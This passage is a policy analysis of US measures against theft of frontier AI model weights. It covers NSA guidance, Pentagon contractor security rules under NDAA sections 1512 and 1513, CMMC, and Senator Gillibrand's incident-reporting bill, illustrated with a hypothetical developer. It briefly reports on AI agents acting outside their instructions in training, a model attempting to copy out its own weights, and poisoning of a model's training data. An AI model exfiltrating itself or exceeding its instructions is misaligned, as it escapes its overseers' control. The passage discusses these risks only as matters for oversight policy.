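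The White House commitments of 2023 aren't an encouraging precedent, since David Evan Harris had seen very little clear progress on them a year later. Under NSA guidance, companies don't even have to promise anything.

Voluntary guidance can gain force later if others use it. In a trade secrets case, a court could compare Larch's precautions with the NSA's advice to decide whether Larch took reasonable care of its secrets. If the FRONTIER Act becomes law, the Commerce Department could draw on the advice when setting minimum requirements under it. Government customers could also write the advice into contracts. Sections 1512 and 1513 of the same defence act separately address the security of the Pentagon's AI. All of these uses of the guidance depend on when the NSA publishes it and how much of it is classified.

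### What the NSA had published by December 2026

No public document up to early December 2026 appears to be the guidance that section 6601 requires. The AI Security Center's page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, mentions protecting AI systems from theft but does not refer to section 6601. The agency's AI-related announcements are weaker evidence, since in July 2026 the newest one listed in NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* was from December 2025, even though the agency had released AI guidance after that. The NSA may also have shared guidance in classified form.

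The law sets no deadline, so the agency cannot be late. Had the law used H.R. 3919's timetable, a progress report would have been due by 18 March 2026 and a final report by 14 September. The House committee's version would have allowed until 18 December 2026, so a year without a report does not by itself indicate neglect. Under either timetable, however, Congress would by now know whether the work had begun.

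The NSA did publish other advice on AI in 2026, and some of it is easy to mistake for the missing guidance. In March it released a document on the AI supply chain. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the document's recommendations, which include checking that data and models are intact, keeping registries of trusted models and recording every component a system depends on. These recommendations overlap with the supply chain part of section 6601. They would help Larch confirm that nobody had tampered with its model, but someone could still copy the model to Beijing without altering it.

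The closest match came in September, when the NSA issued an advisory with the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also say the companies got around location restrictions through a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a model developer blocked one. The advisory recommends ways to limit the damage.

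The advisory gives practical advice about a foreign threat to American models, and the NSA could reasonably count it towards its new function. However, it covers what outsiders can learn from a model's answers, so a developer could follow all of it and still leave its weights exposed. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know about a company's conduct without ordering it, so even this advisory is an imperfect match for a law about theft by states.

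In October the NSA joined CISA and NIST in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) range from technical controls and monitoring to notifying the government. Some would also help against thieves. For example, a developer that monitors its network for unexpected activity might notice an intruder as well as a misbehaving agent. But the agencies define these incidents as actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed, so the definition would not cover a foreign hacker who took control of one of Larch's agents and used it to copy the weights. NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices.

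*Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued later with the White House's cyber office, covered yet another subject, advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

The October document and the centre's page use "super intelligence" where older ones use "artificial intelligence". President Trump began promoting the new term in September 2026, as Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'*. The federal government adopted it, so the AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, presumably with the same legal duties. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

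A reorganisation that began the same month could affect the work more. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, gave the agency 30 days to replace its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for AI and one for cybersecurity. Two current and former officials said the agency's leaders knew that moving so fast would "break things". It was unclear what would happen to the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where section 6504 requires the AI office to sit. The office's page still places it there. To move the office, the NSA may have to ask Congress to change the law, and it cannot simply close the office before December 2027.

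## Security rules for AI sold to the Pentagon

Developers can ignore the advice that the NSA must write under section 6601, but another part of the same defence act could force some of them to protect their weights. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires and to make contractors follow it. The requirement applies only to developers that sell to the Pentagon, and they don't have to comply until the Pentagon writes the rules. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done so.

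### What section 1513 covers

Section 1513 applies to any AI system the Pentagon acquires and to the components involved in developing and running it, including model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to build it. These details include know-how, so design notes like those a hacker took from OpenAI in 2023 would be covered if they described a model the Pentagon had bought.

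The rules would bind any company that has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. They would therefore cover a cloud company that only stores a developer's weights for the Pentagon. It is less clear whether they would bind a developer that sells through another company, because the developer may have no agreement of its own with the Pentagon, and Congress did not mention subcontractors.

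The framework must address the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, deliberate tampering, and supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data. It must also cover insider threats, monitoring, incident reporting and staff training. Congress described insider threats as a risk involving the Pentagon's own workforce, whereas the engineers in William Saunders's testimony worked for a developer. The Pentagon could still write rules about contractors' staff, since the framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

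Congress wanted the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems, which may interest attackers most. The strictest requirements on contractors must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", a legal term for government systems that handle intelligence, military command or classified information. Foreign states are the main threat to such systems, though Congress did not mention them here. Most frontier developers probably fall well short of this level of protection today.

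The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of any rule against the harm of slowing AI development. If the strictest requirements would delay the next model from Larch, the imaginary developer, the Secretary could decide that the delay would hurt the United States more than the risk of theft. Congress set the level of protection for the top tier but largely let the Secretary decide which models belong in it, so a Secretary who worried about delay could put almost no models in it.

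### How CMMC works

The Pentagon has to put the new requirements into its procurement regulations or take similar action. Congress also wanted it to build the framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) describes CMMC as a mandatory programme for contractors that handle government information that is connected with a federal contract or is sensitive but unclassified. More sensitive work requires a higher level of certification. At Level 1 a company assesses itself. At Level 2 it either assesses itself or hires an approved outside assessor, depending on the contract, and at Level 3 government assessors inspect it.

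CMMC was not designed for model weights, which usually belong to the developer, not the government. Larch could pass an assessment of the network where it keeps the Pentagon's documents while storing its weights on another network that the assessors never examined. Extending CMMC to AI would mean changing what assessors examine as well as adding requirements.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, which was due to start in November and would have required many more contractors to hire outside assessors. Officials also told contracting staff to remove existing requirements for outside and government assessments from contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Companies must still assess themselves and follow the security rules in their contracts.

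If the Pentagon added AI rules to CMMC in its present form, it would mostly have to rely on developers' assessments of their own security. Companies have a reason to report honestly, because knowingly misreporting their security risks a fraud claim. But Larch might honestly believe that few engineers could copy its weights and be wrong, and an outside assessor would be more likely to find the mistake.

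### The contractors' objections

The Pentagon suspended the CMMC deadlines mainly because of cost. Its memo said that CMMC imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small businesses and companies new to defence work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of over $7 billion for the cost to small businesses.

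The Pentagon then asked contractors for comment and received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors also complained that officials were inconsistent in what they marked as sensitive, which made it harder to know what to protect. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said CMMC relied too much on assessments at a single point in time.

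That criticism applies especially to AI. Larch might pass an inspection in March, copy its weights to a new data centre in April and give 50 more engineers access in May. By June, the March certificate would be weak evidence of Larch's security. Continuous monitoring would help more, and section 1513 already requires the Pentagon to evaluate commercial products that do this.

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed the retreat, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was not the moment to loosen the standard. In October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

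The cost argument is weaker for frontier developers than for small manufacturers. A machine shop with 20 employees may have no full-time computer security staff, while a company that spends billions on AI can afford a large security team. For a frontier developer, delays to research are probably a bigger problem than the expense.

Overlapping rules could be a problem for both. Section 1533 of the same defence act orders a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models that includes security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Unless the Pentagon coordinates the two sets of rules, Larch could have to prove the same thing twice to different officials.

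### Which of Larch's models the rules could reach

Suppose an AI company called Larch sells its model Larch 4 to the Pentagon, which runs it on government servers. Larch also offers Larch 4 to the public from its own servers. It has a homework helper, Larch Tutor, that the Pentagon has never bought, and it is training Larch 5, the successor to Larch 4.

| Larch's system | Could rules under section 1513 apply? |
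|---|---|
| Larch 4 on the Pentagon's servers | Yes |
| The same Larch 4 weights on Larch's servers | Probably, because they are the weights of a system the Pentagon acquired |
| Larch Tutor | No |
| Larch 5, before release | Generally not, unless the Pentagon acquires it |

The second row matters most for theft. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the easiest one to steal. The rules would achieve very little if the Pentagon protected its own copy of Larch 4 but ignored the identical file on Larch's servers. The definition seems broad enough to include both copies, but Congress also wanted the requirements "narrowly tailored". Larch's lawyers would probably argue that the company's public service was outside the contract.

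The gap for unreleased models is more serious, since they may be the most valuable targets. The rules might still apply during training if the Pentagon paid Larch to develop Larch 5. If Larch used Larch 5 to generate training data for an update to Larch 4, the Pentagon could treat Larch 5 as a component involved in developing a system it had bought. If Larch kept both models on the same network, better security for one would also help protect the other. But section 1513 doesn't require any company to protect an unreleased model just because it is dangerous or valuable.

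### Whether the rules would spread

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had supported the NSA playbook, also lobbied for section 1513. It argues that the rules will give companies a market incentive to build in security from the start, including protection against model theft. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *CMMC for AI* (2026) that the Pentagon's requirements could become a standard for the wider industry because it buys so much.

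The Pentagon's security standard could spread to other customers in two ways. Larch might find it cheaper to run one secure system than to maintain a strict one for the Pentagon and a looser one for everyone else. Banks and hospitals might also start asking for the Pentagon's standard so they don't have to write their own.

The first way depends on how much the Pentagon spends. If Larch earned $20 million a year from the Pentagon and securing all its weights cost $60 million, it would do better to drop the contract. It could also build a separate, well-protected system for a special military model and leave the security of its other models unchanged. The argument is stronger for a developer that expects defence work to become a large part of its business.

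Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) gives a different reason to welcome the rules. The group, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thinks they could help the Pentagon guard against people who secretly alter a model's goals or poison its training data. The Pentagon has a strong interest in preventing such tampering, which could make its own systems fail. It may care less about the theft of Larch 4, because the original would still work after being copied.

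### The deadlines in 2026

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It requires only a progress update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets clearer deadlines but covers the Pentagon's own practices. It gives the Pentagon the same 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy, which must address threats including tampering, data leaks and "model extraction", and set standards for testing and monitoring. It also requires a report by 31 August on the Pentagon's current practices and their gaps. The policy could shape what the Pentagon later demands of contractors, but does not itself bind them.

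The Congressional Research Service described both sections in April 2026 without reporting any progress on them. In August an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, noted that the section 1512 report was still due. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the policy, the report or the section 1513 update. It may still have met all three deadlines, because Congress did not require it to publish any of them.

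Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* says that changes to procurement regulations can take two to four years or longer after Congress orders them. On that timetable, the AI contract rules would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029, or later. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act, and the Pentagon did not finalise it until autumn 2025.

### Gillibrand's reporting bill

Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a faster but narrower duty on 2 June 2026. Her bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report security incidents. Much of the bill concerns how the military uses AI, including a ban on letting it choose targets for nuclear weapons.

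The first incident on Gillibrand's list is the theft, unauthorised access or exfiltration of model weights. This includes attempts by a model to copy out its own weights, and credible evidence of attempted thefts. A company would have to make its first report within 72 hours of discovering such an incident. The Pentagon would pass the report to the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify the Senate and House Armed Services Committees within seven days.

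The bill would cover more of Larch's business than section 1513 does. Once Larch supplied a frontier model to the Pentagon, it would have to report incidents involving any model it "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided". Read literally, that wording includes Larch Tutor and the unreleased Larch 5. That breadth makes sense for a reporting duty, because the Pentagon would want to know if a foreign power had stolen Larch 5, whether or not the Pentagon planned to buy it.

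Pentagon officials would have to add the reporting clause to existing contracts within 90 days of the bill's enactment, so companies would not have to wait years for new regulations. However, the duty would apply only to suppliers of models the Secretary had designated as frontier models, so no company would have to report if the Secretary designated none.

Gillibrand's bill also leaves the deadline for reporting weaknesses unclear. If Larch found that hundreds of engineers could bypass its access controls, it might have to report this within 72 hours as a "material vulnerability" to weight theft, or within seven days under a separate entry for access control failures. The Pentagon could settle this in the guidance it would have to write. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a company might have to report a theft to both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, since Gillibrand's bill would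 leave other reporting duties in place.

The reporting section would not require Larch to fix the weakness. Larch could meet its duty under the bill by telling the Pentagon that its access controls had failed, although the Pentagon would probably then insist on changes.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which approved its annual defence bill eight days later. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's provisions on military AI largely followed proposals by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Reed had backed security standards for model weights in 2024, but the committee's summary of its bill doesn't mention weight theft. It describes a central store of incident reports, security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents, and grants to help small contractors pay for CMMC certification.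 The full bill may address theft, but there is no public sign that the committee adopted Gillibrand's reporting duty.

A House subcommittee's draft from May also included an AI incident programme. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, breaks its approved limits, fails badly at its task or comes close to causing serious harm. If a hacker copied Larch's weights, the theft would not count as an incident, because the model would keep working as before. The flaw that let the hacker in might count as a reportable vulnerability, but the programme covers only AI within the Pentagon, not a developer's other models.

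The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill could help developers indirectly by extending until 2035 a 2015 law on voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the extension in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) because the law was due to expire in December 2026. When the Chamber wrote on 6 October, the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the bill.
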